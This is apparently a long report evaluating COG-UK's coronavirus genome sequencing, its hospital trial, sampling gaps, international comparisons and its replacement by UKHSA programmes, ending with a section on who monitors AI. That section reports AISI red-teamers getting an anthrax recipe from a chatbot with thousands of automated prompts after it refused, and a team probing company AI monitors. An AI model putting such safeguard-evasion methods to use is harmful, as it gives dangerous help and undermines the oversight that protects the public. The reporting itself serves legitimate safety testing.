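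This is weak evidence of impact. COG-UK paid for the evaluation and supplied the figures, which nobody audited. The interviewees had all been involved with the consortium, so an official who had ignored its reports was unlikely to be among them. The evaluation started well into the pandemic and relied partly on people's memories. Marjanovic and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare what happened with what would have happened without COG-UK. They were still confident that the interviews were varied enough, and the figures specific enough, to support an objective analysis.

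Even if all these figures are correct, most of them measure only how much work COG-UK did. Officials received genomic evidence in the 36 reports, but they might have made the same decisions without it. The 800 trainees may have had a day's course or several months in a laboratory, and some may never have sequenced anything again.

In her evidence to the Covid-19 Inquiry, Sharon Peacock lists six "definable contributions" to the pandemic response, from advancing scientific knowledge to influencing sequencing abroad. These match the evaluation's main findings almost word for word, so they are better read as a summary of it than as independent support.

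### The research funder's evaluation

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the parent body of the Medical Research Council, commissioned an evaluation of its pandemic funding as a whole. *Impact evaluation of UKRI's R&I funding response to COVID-19* (Kolarz, Rosemberg and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,194 awards worth £501 million. The evaluators surveyed and interviewed researchers, spoke to government scientific advisers, and wrote case studies. One case study is about COG-UK and six other projects on surveillance and modelling.

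The full case study, in an annex that UKRI published, describes how genome sequencing informed a government decision. COG-UK helped to identify Alpha quickly, and modellers at Imperial College London estimated that it was up to 70% more transmissible. Boris Johnson quoted that figure when he announced new restrictions on 19 December 2020. This is better evidence than a count of reports because readers can check each step. However, the case study leaves out the Lighthouse Labs, whose S-gene results went into the estimates, and the 70% figure turned out to be too high.

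The evaluation also credits COG-UK with helping the public health agencies increase their sequencing capacity seventy-fold. Before the pandemic, PHE sequenced about 50,000 genomes a year. In one week of April 2022, laboratories across the UK sequenced about 70,000 coronavirus genomes, a rate of 3.6 million a year, or 73 times as many. The increase was huge, but the comparison exaggerates it because it sets one agency's annual total against a single busy week for the whole country, including laboratories outside the agencies. PHE's earlier work also included bacteria, such as the one that causes tuberculosis, whose genomes are far longer than the coronavirus's.

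Kolarz and colleagues also tried to put a monetary value on the benefits of UKRI's spending. They estimated that reopening schools and the economy sooner was worth more than £1.7 trillion. If UKRI's research accounted for 1% of this, the benefit would be £17 billion, and at 0.1% it would be about five times what UKRI had spent on new awards. But these percentages are assumptions, and at 0.01% the benefit would be £170 million, or about half of the spending. The calculation also covers hundreds of projects and doesn't separate out COG-UK's share.

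The evaluators asked science and innovation experts what would have happened without UKRI's research. Six of them (40%) said there would have been delays in research and in the return to normal life. This question is closer to the right one than anything in the RAND evaluation, but the answers are still a few people's opinions about a very large programme.

### A trial on hospital wards

COG-UK also ran a study of whether genome sequencing could reduce the infections patients caught in hospital. This is the best test of the consortium's practical value, because the researchers registered their plan in advance and compared periods with and without the sequencing reports. *Effectiveness of rapid SARS-CoV-2 genome sequencing in supporting infection control* (Stirrup, Blackstone and colleagues, 2022) covered 14 NHS hospital trusts between October 2020 and April 2021. COG-UK's grant paid for the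 study and Peacock was one of the authors, so the researchers had no obvious reason to want a disappointing result.

Each trust was to collect data for four weeks without the reports. For another eight weeks, laboratories aimed to return a report within 48 hours of a patient's swab. For a further four weeks, the target was five to ten days. *Protocol for the COG-UK hospital-onset COVID-19 infection (HOCI) multicentre interventional clinical study* describes this slower phase as mimicking a central laboratory. Some trusts did the rapid phase first and others the slower one, but the researchers didn't randomise the order. One trust refused to do the slower phase because it would have been worse than its normal service.

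The one-page report compared the patient's virus with others from the same hospital and the surrounding area. On the invented ward, the infection control team could have learned from it that Dora's infection was probably linked to Ewan's but not to the other three.

The study included 2,170 patients, slightly fewer than the 2,380 planned. All had first tested positive more than 48 hours after admission, and nobody had suspected COVID-19 when they arrived. Their median age was 77, and four in five had another significant illness.

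| | Rapid phase | Slower phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 48 hours | 5–10 days |
| Patients | 947 | 373 |
| Reports that arrived at all | 46% | 58% |
| Reports that arrived on target | 5% | 21% |
| Median time for those that arrived | 5 days | 13 days |
| Cases in which staff changed what they did | 7.8% | 7.4% |
| Rate of hospital-acquired infection, relative to no reports | 0.85 (0.48 to 1.50) | 1.60 (0.85 to 3.01) |

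The last row adjusts for how common the virus was in the hospital and in the local area. A figure of 0.85 means 15% fewer infections than in the period without reports. But the 95% confidence interval, in brackets, runs from roughly half as many infections to 50% more, so we can't tell from the study whether rapid sequencing helped a lot, did nothing or did harm.

The obvious explanation is that the hospitals rarely received the service the study was meant to test. Only 44 of the 947 patients in the rapid phase had a report within 48 hours. No trust met the target for most of its patients in either phase.

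Faster reports might still have made no difference that the study could detect. Across both phases, staff changed their practice in 99 of 1,314 cases. If each change prevented one further infection, the reports would have cut the total by 7%, from 1,413 to 1,314. A reduction of that size would be worth having, but a study with such wide intervals would almost certainly miss it.

Hospitals also had too few side rooms and staff to do much with a report, however quickly it came. The study coincided with the worst winter of the pandemic, and in some weeks more than half of the inpatients at several trusts had the virus. Staff described being "deluged", and one said that with so many wards affected, "your actions are kind of the same regardless".

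About 12% of the reports that arrived revealed a link to another patient that the infection control team had missed, and 6% ruled out an outbreak that the team had suspected. In 92% of cases, though, the report supported what staff were already doing. Staff said 64% of the reports were useful, often because they were reassuring.

There is some evidence that speed mattered. At the seven trusts that ran the rapid phase best, staff changed their practice in 21% of cases when the report arrived within five days, and very rarely when it arrived later. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, and many of the quick reports came from one trust.

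Stirrup and colleagues argue that their result isn't strong evidence against sequencing in hospitals, because the hospitals were under extreme strain at the time. This argument is fair for a normal winter, when a hospital has a few outbreaks and room to isolate people. It is weaker as a defence of sequencing in an emergency, because hospitals are most likely to be overwhelmed during the worst part of a pandemic.

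One useful finding didn't depend on speed. Official statistics counted an infection as probably caught in hospital only if it appeared at least eight days after admission. The reports suggested that 79% of the infections that appeared three to seven days after admission had also started in hospital, so the official definition was missing many of them. That matters for national policy even if the genomes are weeks old.

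### Whose viruses were missing?

The accuracy of COG-UK's national picture depended on how representative its sample was. *Representativeness of whole-genome sequencing approaches in England* (Twohig, Harman and colleagues, 2023) compared people whose viruses had been sequenced with everyone who had a positive PCR test. England had 5,810,945 such cases between March 2020 and August 2021, and 688,203 of them (11.8%) had a usable genome that the researchers could link to the patient's record.

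For each group, they compared its share of the sequenced cases with its share of all cases. A ratio of 1 means that the group had its fair share of genomes, and a ratio below 1 means that it had too few. The differences between regions were large at first:

| Period | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March to July 2020 | West Midlands, 0.4 | East of England, 2.1 |
| August 2020 to April 2021 | South West, 0.7 | North West, 1.3 |
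| May to August 2021 | North East, 0.8 | North West, 1.1 |

In the first period, a case in the East of England was about five times as likely to have its viral genome sequenced as one in the West Midlands. The East of England includes Cambridge and the Sanger Institute, and Twohig and colleagues think the gap may simply reflect where the laboratories were. A new lineage could have spread for longer in the West Midlands than in the East of England before anyone detected it.

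By contrast, the study found that poorer people and ethnic minorities were over-represented. People in the most deprived fifth of areas were the most likely to have their viruses sequenced, and those in the least deprived fifth were the least likely, though the gap had narrowed by the summer of 2021. Asian people had a ratio of 1.4 in the first period and 1.2 in the third. One possible reason is that these groups were more often ill enough to be in hospital, where laboratories sequenced a higher proportion of samples. Another is that officials directed sequencing at places where new variants were spreading. The likelihood of sequencing differed little by age or sex.

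Some of the imbalance was deliberate. Between August 2020 and April 2021, recent travellers were 0.5% of cases but about 1.8% of sequenced cases, a ratio of 3.6. Oversampling travellers was sensible for catching variants as they arrived, but it would make an imported variant look more common than it was unless analysts corrected for it.

Twohig and colleagues call the sample broadly representative, and their figures for the later periods support this. Most of the team worked for UKHSA, which ran much of the system, but they had access to individual records that outsiders couldn't use. The more serious limitation is that they could compare sequenced cases only with confirmed ones. About 80% of England's confirmed cases in March 2020 had a genome, but most infected people couldn't get a test. Peacock's statement gives the order of priority that officials set on 11 March for laboratories short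 of tests. Patients who needed critical care came first, people with symptoms in the community came fourth or fifth, and contacts of known cases came last.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), which covers the whole testing system from January 2020 to June 2022, helps to explain the shortage. The UK had developed a reliable test in January 2020, but it lacked coordinated laboratory capacity and had stopped widespread community testing by March. This left policymakers with limited data on how the virus was spreading, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. COG-UK couldn't fill the gap because it depended on the same tests.

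Coverage also fell when cases rose. At the end of January 2021, near the height of the Alpha wave, laboratories were sequencing 13% of Pillar 2 cases. By the end of May, with far fewer cases and much more capacity, they were sequencing 73.5%. COG-UK was therefore much better placed to follow Delta as it arrived than it had been with Alpha.

### Decisions that genomic evidence changed

The restrictions of December 2020 are the clearest example. The discovery of Alpha gave ministers a reason to abandon a Christmas plan they had publicly defended.

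Delta affected at least two decisions. In May 2021 the government shortened the gap between vaccine doses from twelve weeks to eight for people over 50 and others at high risk. In June it postponed the last step out of lockdown by four weeks, because modellers thought Delta had made the outcome too uncertain. Kolarz and colleagues report a modelled estimate that the delay reduced the peak in hospital admissions by about 30%. Credit for any reduction belongs to the modellers and the vaccination programme as well as to sequencing, but the modellers needed to know how fast Delta was replacing Alpha, which required telling the two variants apart.

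Vaccine policy also depended on being able to tell variants apart. Kolarz and colleagues cite figures showing that two doses of the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine were 86% effective against hospital admission with Alpha and 92% effective with Delta. Researchers could produce separate figures only because they knew or could infer which variant each patient had. The results were reassuring and allowed the government to keep using the vaccines it had. Evaluators can easily overlook evidence that supports an existing policy, because no visible decision follows from it.

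### Knowledge that came too late or went unused

COG-UK's first report reached SAGE when the country was already in lockdown, and its first genome of Alpha went unrecognised for about two months.

In other cases, the government had the knowledge and didn't act. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Inquiry, calls February 2020 "a lost month" in her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*. All four governments knew that up to 80% of the population could be infected in a reasonable worst case and that the test and trace system was inadequate. COG-UK didn't exist yet, but even if it had, a few hundred genomes probably wouldn't have changed the minds of ministers who knew this and hadn't acted.

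A rough calculation shows how much the response to Alpha depended on acting quickly. In November 2020 each person with Alpha infected about 1.45 others, and a generation of infections lasted about 6.5 days. At that rate, infections grow by about half each week:

1.45^(7/6.5) ≈ 1.49

If COG-UK brought the December restrictions forward by one week, there would have been about a third fewer Alpha infections when they began. But another 16 days passed before Johnson announced a national lockdown. If Alpha had kept growing at the November rate, infections would have risen 2.5-fold in that time:

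1.45^(16/6.5) ≈ 2.5

The true growth rate is uncertain, and the December restrictions probably lowered it somewhat. Even so, the wait for a lockdown could easily have done more harm than getting the warning a week earlier had prevented.

The one week is an invented figure, since nobody knows how much time COG-UK saved. Without COG-UK, PHE and several universities would still have done some sequencing. The Lighthouse Labs would also have noticed the S-gene failures, and somebody would have sequenced a few of those samples to find out why. The UK would probably have recognised Alpha anyway, perhaps a few weeks later and with much less idea of how far it had spread.

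### South Africa, Denmark and the United States

Other countries offer a rough comparison, because each organised its sequencing differently.

South Africa had a network similar to COG-UK but much smaller. The Network for Genomic Surveillance in South Africa began in 2020 and linked university laboratories with the National Health Laboratory Service, which runs the country's public laboratories. Tulio de Oliveira, then at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, led it. It relied on research grants from the South African government and other funders, which probably totalled far less than COG-UK's £37 million. By late 2021 South Africa had sequenced only about 1% of its confirmed cases.

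Yet the network found two of the most important variants of the pandemic. It announced Beta on 18 December 2020, the day PHE designated Alpha a variant of concern. South Africa reported Omicron to the World Health Organization on 24 November 2021, 15 days after the date of the earliest sample known at the time, compared with 79 days for Alpha.

The comparison makes South Africa look a little better than it should, because Omicron spread much faster than Alpha and so stood out sooner. Omicron also caused S-gene target failure, which a private laboratory noticed and which scientists already knew how to interpret from Alpha. But South Africa's record shows that a country can find a dangerous variant quickly with few genomes, if it gets samples from the right place and experts look at them straight away.

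In March 2020 Denmark's state institute for infectious diseases, the Statens Serum Institut, formed a sequencing consortium with Aalborg University. Denmark has fewer than six million people and tested them on a very large scale. By early 2021 it was sequencing most of its positive tests, while the UK was sequencing a small fraction. Danish scientists could therefore track Alpha closely from when it was still rare, and they warned that it would become dominant even while total cases were falling.

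Denmark also shows that a government can act too hastily on genomic evidence. In November 2020 it ordered farmers to kill all of the country's mink, after scientists found that a mutated form of the virus had passed from mink to people and might weaken the protection from vaccines. The government then had to admit that it had no legal authority to order farmers to kill healthy herds. Within weeks officials said that the variant had probably died out. The cull may have helped to prevent other mink variants, but the evidence on this variant was thin.

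In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched a consortium called SPHERES in the spring of 2020. Its members were at least as varied as COG-UK's, and included federal and state laboratories, universities and companies. But it mainly coordinated laboratories that had their own funding, samples and priorities. By the end of 2020 the country had sequenced well under 1% of its cases. Coverage improved during 2021, when the CDC paid commercial laboratories to sequence samples and the government committed $1.7 billion to expanding the work.

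The share of cases sequenced is a poor measure of success on its own, since South Africa's was also very low. Discoveries are an imperfect measure too, because a country can only discover a variant that is spreading there. Denmark had the best coverage of the four but didn't discover Alpha, Beta, Delta or Omicron. The UK's record might have been less impressive if Alpha had emerged in Belgium.

### Was it the hybrid form?

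COG-UK was a hybrid consortium, a network in which universities and state bodies use state money to do one public job together. This form can't by itself explain what COG-UK achieved, because the South African, Danish and American networks also combined universities with public laboratories, and their results were very different.

Money explains some of the difference. COG-UK had a central fund and paid laboratories for each genome they uploaded, while SPHERES had no comparable way to make its members sequence for the whole country. American coverage rose once the government started buying sequencing directly, partly from companies. That suggests a government can get many genomes sequenced without a consortium of universities. In the UK, too, most of the genomes came from the Sanger Institute, which needed funding, robots and a steady supply of samples more than a partnership of 21 institutions.

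The supply of samples probably mattered as much as the money. The UK and Denmark had large national testing programmes, and South Africa's public laboratories belonged to one service. In the United States, thousands of hospitals, companies and state laboratories did the testing, and many threw away their positive samples. A consortium could not easily have fixed this by adding scientists.

All four countries had skilled scientists, but their skills were more useful where infrastructure or sequencing work was already in place. The UKRI case study concludes that COG-UK's surveillance would have been impossible without CLIMB, and that very few other countries, if any, had an equivalent. De Oliveira's group had spent years sequencing HIV and other viruses before the pandemic.

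The hospital study allows a comparison within COG-UK. All 14 trusts were linked to a COG-UK sequencing laboratory and used the same reporting tool, but some returned far more reports than others. Stirrup and colleagues found that trusts with established genomics teams and on-site sequencers were generally the most successful, so joining the consortium didn't bring the other trusts up to their level.

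The hybrid form seems to have helped COG-UK most in starting quickly and interpreting the data. It brought volunteer academics into regular meetings with the officials who investigated outbreaks. PHE would have found it hard to hire such people in March 2020, whatever it paid. A comparison of only four countries, with so many differences between them, can't show how much of COG-UK's success the hybrid form explains.

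## Why was COG-UK closed, and what replaced it?

COG-UK closed at the end of March 2023, when its grant ended. By then the public health agencies had been running routine coronavirus sequencing for about 18 months, and the government had cut back the testing that supplied most of the samples. In England, UKHSA now has a genomics programme that covers many diseases. It employs some of the people who worked with COG-UK and uses the same computing platform, but its new projects are far smaller.

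### The handover of 2021

In its first grant proposal, COG-UK promised that its new equipment, software and trained staff would remain after the pandemic as an asset for the NHS and the government, according to Pandemic PACT. The Wellcome Sanger Institute also lists long-term capacity in the NHS, the agencies and universities among the consortium's aims. COG-UK intended to leave this capacity behind, so its closure doesn't by itself mean that it failed.

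The agencies took over routine sequencing between April and September 2021. Universities and research institutes kept some sequencing sites available in case demand surged, as Marjanovic and colleagues reported.

The handover changed relatively little for most samples, because the Sanger Institute was already sequencing most of the UK's genomes and carried on afterwards. It had started working directly with the government's health protection agency in early 2021. By May 2022 it was sending UKHSA hourly reports of the variants it found, and had sequenced more than 2.5 million genomes, about 20% of the world's public total. The handover changed much more for the university laboratories, which lost their routine work and the funding that came with it.

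From September 2021 COG-UK concentrated on data linkage, research and training. Its analysts worked with other research groups to connect viral genomes to vaccination records, hospital admissions and patients' own genomes. It also used nearly £1 million from the Foreign Office and Wellcome to set up COG-Train, an online training programme that reached thousands of people in more than 100 countries.

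### The cuts of April 2022

On 1 April 2022 the government stopped funding free tests. The New York Times (2022) reported that it also closed two of the country's routine infection surveys, scaled back a third, and cancelled or paused its sewage sampling. The surveys had just estimated that a record one person in 13 was infected. "I don't understand what the strategy is," said Christophe Fraser, an epidemiologist at the University of Oxford.

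The government cited the success of the vaccines and the high cost of its COVID-19 programmes. It said it would keep sequencing, particularly in hospitals. Jeffrey Barrett, who had led the Sanger Institute's coronavirus sequencing, accepted that mass testing was expensive and that governments were in a difficult position. But he worried that deep cuts to sequencing would leave the country unprepared for a new variant.

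The Sanger Institute had received most of its samples from nine Lighthouse Labs. By the end of May, its samples came from only one of these, the Rosalind Franklin laboratory, and from the Office for National Statistics' infection survey. The survey samples arrived without dates or places, so the Sanger Institute couldn't show them on its public dashboard. It stopped updating the dashboard in late March 2023, the month COG-UK closed, because it was sequencing so few samples.

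Steven Paterson, a geneticist at the University of Liverpool, estimated that the UK's sequencing could fall by 80%. If laboratories sequence a fifth as many infections, a new variant must infect five times as many people before they have the same chance of catching it. Alpha's infections grew about 1.49-fold a week in November 2020, and at that rate a fivefold increase takes about four weeks:

1.49^4 ≈ 4.9

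The calculation assumes that the remaining samples were as representative as before. They were probably less representative, because a larger share came from hospitals. But a four-week delay was less dangerous in 2022 than in 2020, because most people had been vaccinated. The UK had also been sequencing so many samples that it could sequence far fewer and still find a variant fairly early.

A country can also manage with much less sequencing, as South Africa did. Its network had cost $2.1 million since early 2020, less than a twentieth of COG-UK's funding, and sequenced a few hundred genomes a week. Tulio de Oliveira credited its success to choosing samples at random from every province. This makes the UK's cuts harder to defend, because the surveys it closed or reduced were the ones that tested people at random.

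Denmark cut its testing by nearly 90% from a peak in January 2022, but it was expanding its sewage testing and could restart mass testing if the sewage showed an alarming rise. The UK was reducing mass testing and sewage testing at the same time.

COG-UK had handed over its routine work to the agencies months before the cuts, so the cuts affected the agencies' service. If COG-UK had still been doing the sequencing, it would have lost its samples too. Keeping the consortium open would have done little to prevent the fall in sequencing unless somebody had also paid for the tests.

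### Was the handover a success?

There is a good case for handing COG-UK's work to the public health agencies. They are responsible for disease control and can see patient records, while most of COG-UK's scientists had other research to return to. *Public health genomics capacity assessment*, a study of Canada's laboratories, argues more generally that it was right to call on universities in the emergency, but that permanent capacity belongs in public health laboratories because a university's main job is research.

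The UK's output after the handover supports this reading. COG-UK had sequenced about 800,000 genomes by the end of July 2021. UKHSA's *mSCAPE* (2025), a set of slides about the agency's newer work, gives a total of 2,820,245 sequenced cases. So roughly 70% of the sequencing happened after July 2021, when the handover was well under way. The quality of the analysis also seems to have held up. In early 2022, British researchers established that BA.2, a form of Omicron, spread more easily than other forms but was no more likely to put people in hospital.

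The case against the handover is about the people and relationships that made COG-UK work. Marjanovic and colleagues found that some members had paused their careers to join and depended on COG-UK's money. These members lost out when the sequencing and its funding moved to the agencies. The evaluators don't say how many were affected or what became of them. They were probably a minority, since most members were volunteers, but junior scientists on short contracts had more to lose than professors. COG-UK later gave some early-career scientists small grants to restart research that the pandemic had delayed.

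The evaluators say the decision to move the work also caused "communication challenges". They give no details, but people who had given the consortium so much of their time may well have had strong feelings about how they learned it was ending.

The links between the four nations also weakened. In COG-UK, all four agencies sat on a committee that oversaw a shared budget, and their laboratories used one database. UKHSA's work mostly covers England, though it belongs to a Four Nations subgroup on genomics that shares good practice, and it leads the development of tuberculosis software for all four countries. These arrangements are useful, but a group that shares good practice has much less influence over laboratories than a committee that oversees a budget.

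Marjanovic and colleagues expected problems of this kind. They advised the government to sustain "the ecosystem that has been built around" COG-UK, such as trained staff, linked data and working relationships between universities, hospitals and agencies, but not necessarily the network itself. They thought this would take a long-term plan for all four nations, steady funding so that the system didn't rely too heavily on goodwill, and new career paths in both universities and the agencies. Marjanovic made the same argument for a more sustainable workforce in RAND (2022), which announced the evaluation.

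The Canadian study gives one reason governments often neglect such advice. A public health laboratory pays for sequencing out of its own budget, but most of the benefit occurs elsewhere, because fewer people fall ill or need hospital beds. Canada's PulseNet network, which uses sequencing to investigate outbreaks, began largely on short-term grants. It saved lives and money, yet before the pandemic it struggled to get lasting funding for staff and materials.

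On balance, the UK succeeded in moving the sequencing service from universities to the state, but made less effort to keep the network that had created it. The largest fall in sequencing came from the decision to stop mass testing, so the handover was not to blame for everything that followed.

### UKHSA's genomics programme

In January 2024 UKHSA published its *Pathogen Genomics Strategy*, a five-year strategy for England. Its three priorities are antimicrobial resistance (microbes that survive drugs), emerging infections, and diseases that vaccines can prevent. It includes several things the evaluators had asked for, such as career paths for specialists, better links between genomes and health data, and cooperation with universities and the devolved nations.

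The programme to carry it out soon had less money per year and fewer staff than planned. In June 2024, UKHSA approved £38 million for the two years from April 2024, but then spread it over three years because of "other priorities". This reduced the average from £19 million a year to under £13 million. According to UKHSA's *Advisory Board: Pathogen Genomics Programme* (2025), a recruitment freeze left 26 posts empty. The agency also moved £1.5 million of its £12 million allocation for 2024–25 into 2026–27. Its senior scientific leadership changed three times in 2024, which delayed planning and approvals.

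The £38 million is close to the £37 million COG-UK received, but it has to pay for work on many diseases over three years. UKHSA had also planned to spend much of the first year's money on new staff, whereas COG-UK did not pay for most of its labour. The 26 empty posts are a particular concern because a shortage of secure jobs was already a problem when COG-UK ended.

The programme has still produced some useful work. UKHSA used genomes to assess the risk from avian influenza in 2024, which let it reduce antiviral drug use that winter and lighten its staff's workload. In April 2025 it began sequencing *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes dangerous gut infections in hospitals, at 20 NHS trusts in England. Modellers chose the trusts by studying how patients move between hospitals. They calculated that these 20 would reveal the circulating strains 27% faster than 20 chosen at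 random. COG-UK's early sampling had depended much more on where the laboratories were.

UKHSA's finances also look more secure. In the agency's 2025 review of its science, published in March 2026, interim chief scientific officer Robin May wrote that a three-year funding settlement had allowed it to make longer-term plans for the first time in some years. The agency is preparing to move its main laboratories at Porton and Colindale to a new campus in Harlow. That could give it better facilities, although moving specialist laboratories is likely to be disruptive.

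### Looking for microbes nobody expects

The part of the programme closest to COG-UK is mSCAPE, the Metagenomics Surveillance Collaboration and Analysis Programme. COG-UK's laboratories copied and read the genome of one known virus. In metagenomics, a laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample and uses software to work out which organisms it came from, so the lab can find a microbe that no doctor thought to test for.

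The pilot began accepting data in December 2024, and UKHSA launched it publicly the following month. The samples come from people with severe respiratory infections and from travellers returning to the UK with an unexplained fever. NHS and research laboratories upload the results to a controlled area of CLIMB, the platform that COG-UK had used. UKHSA works on them with the University of Birmingham, the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London. CLIMB also has a secure area where academics can analyse data too sensitive to publish.

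In its first four weeks, mSCAPE received data from 358 clinical samples, 124 positive controls and 84 negative controls. Positive controls contain a known microbe to test whether the method can find it, while negative controls should contain none, so any microbe detected in them indicates contamination. Contamination is a serious problem in metagenomics because a trace of a dangerous virus from a laboratory bench could look like the start of an outbreak. By the 2025 review, NHS sites across the country were sending data.

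About 90 clinical samples a week is far fewer than the 30,000 that COG-UK could sequence in July 2021, but the two systems have different purposes. mSCAPE would be valuable at the start of the next pandemic because it might reveal a new virus among a few very ill people before anyone has a test for it. Once that virus was spreading, officials would need many thousands of genomes from all over the country to follow its variants, which mSCAPE couldn't provide.

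UKHSA is also returning to sewage monitoring. According to its *Sewage detectives* (2026), the agency has monitored wastewater in England for polio for four years, and in September 2026 it announced £3 million to expand PRISM, a programme that tests one sample for many different pathogens. The great advantage of sewage monitoring is that nobody needs to take a test, but it gives little information about how ill a variant makes people because samples can't be matched to individual patients.

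Universities and the state still work together on particular outbreaks. In March 2026 a severe outbreak of meningococcal disease started at a nightclub in Canterbury. UKHSA, the University of Oxford and other institutions sequenced the bacteria to find out why the outbreak was so serious, and announced their results six months later. Not all hospitals routinely use sequencing for infection control. In August 2026 specialists were proposing a national roadmap for it, according to the Healthcare Infection Society's *GENOTIPE SIG featured in The Lancet Microbe publication* (2026).

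### Could COG-UK be rebuilt?

Peacock told the Covid-19 Inquiry in April 2025 that COG-UK could be "recapitulated with appropriate leadership" in another pandemic. She noted that it had left a public record of how it enlisted laboratories, analysed genomes and shared data. She had an obvious reason to think well of her own project, but much of what it relied on does still exist:

| What COG-UK relied on | Position in 2026 |
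| --- | --- |
| Sequencing methods and software | Public and still in use |
| Shared computing | CLIMB is running and hosts mSCAPE |
| Sequencers | COG-UK equipped 17 sites, but its machines are now several years old |
| Trained people | COG-UK trained over 800 by mid-2021, but it is unclear how many still do this work |
| Cooperation between the four nations | A subgroup shares practice, without COG-UK's joint budget |
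| Positive samples | The mass testing programme has gone |

Some people also still link the universities with the state, as Peacock did in 2020. Nicholas Loman, who co-wrote the December 2020 note on Alpha, is a professor at Birmingham and an honorary adviser to UKHSA. Two of his co-authors, Meera Chand and Richard Myers, are among the senior officials responsible for UKHSA's genomics programme.

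The samples would be the hardest part to replace. A new consortium could probably start with a few hundred samples from hospitals, as COG-UK did, but national coverage would again depend on a huge testing system. Peacock was much less confident about testing than about sequencing. She wrote that UKHSA's laboratory network had been in "terminal decline" for 20 years, apart from its highly specialist work. She thought it vital to plan how to bring NHS and research laboratories into an emergency testing system, connect their data and handle patient information.

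For sequencing, she could only say she hoped somebody had made a national plan to scale it up. She had left her post at Public Health England in 2020, so she may not have known about UKHSA's internal plans. Even so, it is worrying that the person who led the last effort didn't know whether there was a plan for the next one.

Several government documents come close to one. The UK's 2023 Biological Security Strategy promised to "scope" a networked system of biological surveillance across the UK, which committed the government to studying the idea but not to building anything. UKHSA's 2024 genomics strategy called for a system that was "resilient, scalable, and rapidly adaptable", but didn't say how many genomes the system should be able to produce in an emergency, which laboratories would help, or who would pay them.

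The most recent candidate to replace COG-UK is a new UK approach to biosurveillance, which the government set out in July 2026 in a progress report, the Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). The office's summary of the report doesn't mention expanding sequencing in a pandemic. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness, prevention and response* (2025), updated on 2 December 2026, is a framework for funding research on new infectious threats. This could matter for a new consortium, since COG-UK began with a research grant. But a way to fund research isn't a plan for collecting and sequencing samples, and it remains unclear whether the UK has such a plan.

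A published plan would help only if the government had the time and money to carry it out. Peacock led the work on Public Health England's first infectious disease strategy, published on 10 September 2019. One of its ten priorities was to strengthen the agency's response to emergencies such as pandemics. The coronavirus emerged within two months of the strategy's completion, before her colleagues could implement it.

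## Who monitors AI today, and what do they not see?

Government institutes and a few independent organisations do most of the outside testing of new AI models, usually with access that developers grant voluntarily. Developers do most of the monitoring of models in use, because their models run on computers they control. Incident reporting has only recently become a legal duty, and the rules differ from place to place.

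### Measuring what new models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is one of the largest public bodies in this field. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Its annual funding is nearly twice what COG-UK received in total.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test a model's safeguards. In one session, four experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, and reports them to the companies to fix.

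Other tests measure a model's abilities. One is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

AI monitors can publish results quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because of its hacking abilities. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. British officials could have heard the findings sooner, since AISI is part of a ministry and its chief technology officer was also the prime minister's AI adviser.

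AISI has no regulatory power, so it can test unreleased models only if their developers agree. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, as Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first. Anthropic didn't give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. By 11 October the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister then said that AISI would keep its early access, as Stan reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

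The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department. The New York Times put its 2026 funding at about $10 million, roughly a ninth of AISI's. CAISSI has a role in the government's framework for testing frontier models before release. The framework is voluntary and tests models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Under the order behind the framework, the government asks companies for previews of powerful new models (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

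Results from CAISSI may now reach the White House faster. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Other people are learning less. An Associated Press story in November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said the "tiny" centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' version, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the White House arrangement was informal and had raised concerns about the centre's independence. A short route to decision makers is useful in an emergency, but it also makes it easier for them to influence or withhold the findings.

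METR, an American non-profit, is the best-known independent evaluator. It tests models that are already public, and companies sometimes give it further access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR can publish without waiting for a minister, but like AISI, it depends on the companies for access to anything unreleased.

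### Watching models in use

A test before release can show what a model is able to do, but not what millions of people will ask it to do. Developers can learn more from usage records. They also run monitors, which are often AI models themselves. These models read the actions of AI agents (models that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision), and sometimes the written reasoning in which the agents plan those actions. If a monitor detects something dangerous, it can block the action before it causes harm.

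Outsiders can check parts of this system. AISI has a team that tries to get past the internal monitors of frontier AI companies, and in July 2026 it published early lessons from the work. These tests help officials judge whether a company would notice a problem, but not how many problems there are.

To learn more directly how AI is used, AISI has had to look for public evidence. It says it analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents to work out which tasks agents perform. A tool here is software that lets an agent do something, such as search a database or send a message. AISI can repeat this analysis without asking any company for data. A count of tools can show that agents are moving into a new kind of work, but not how often they make mistakes there or who those mistakes harm.

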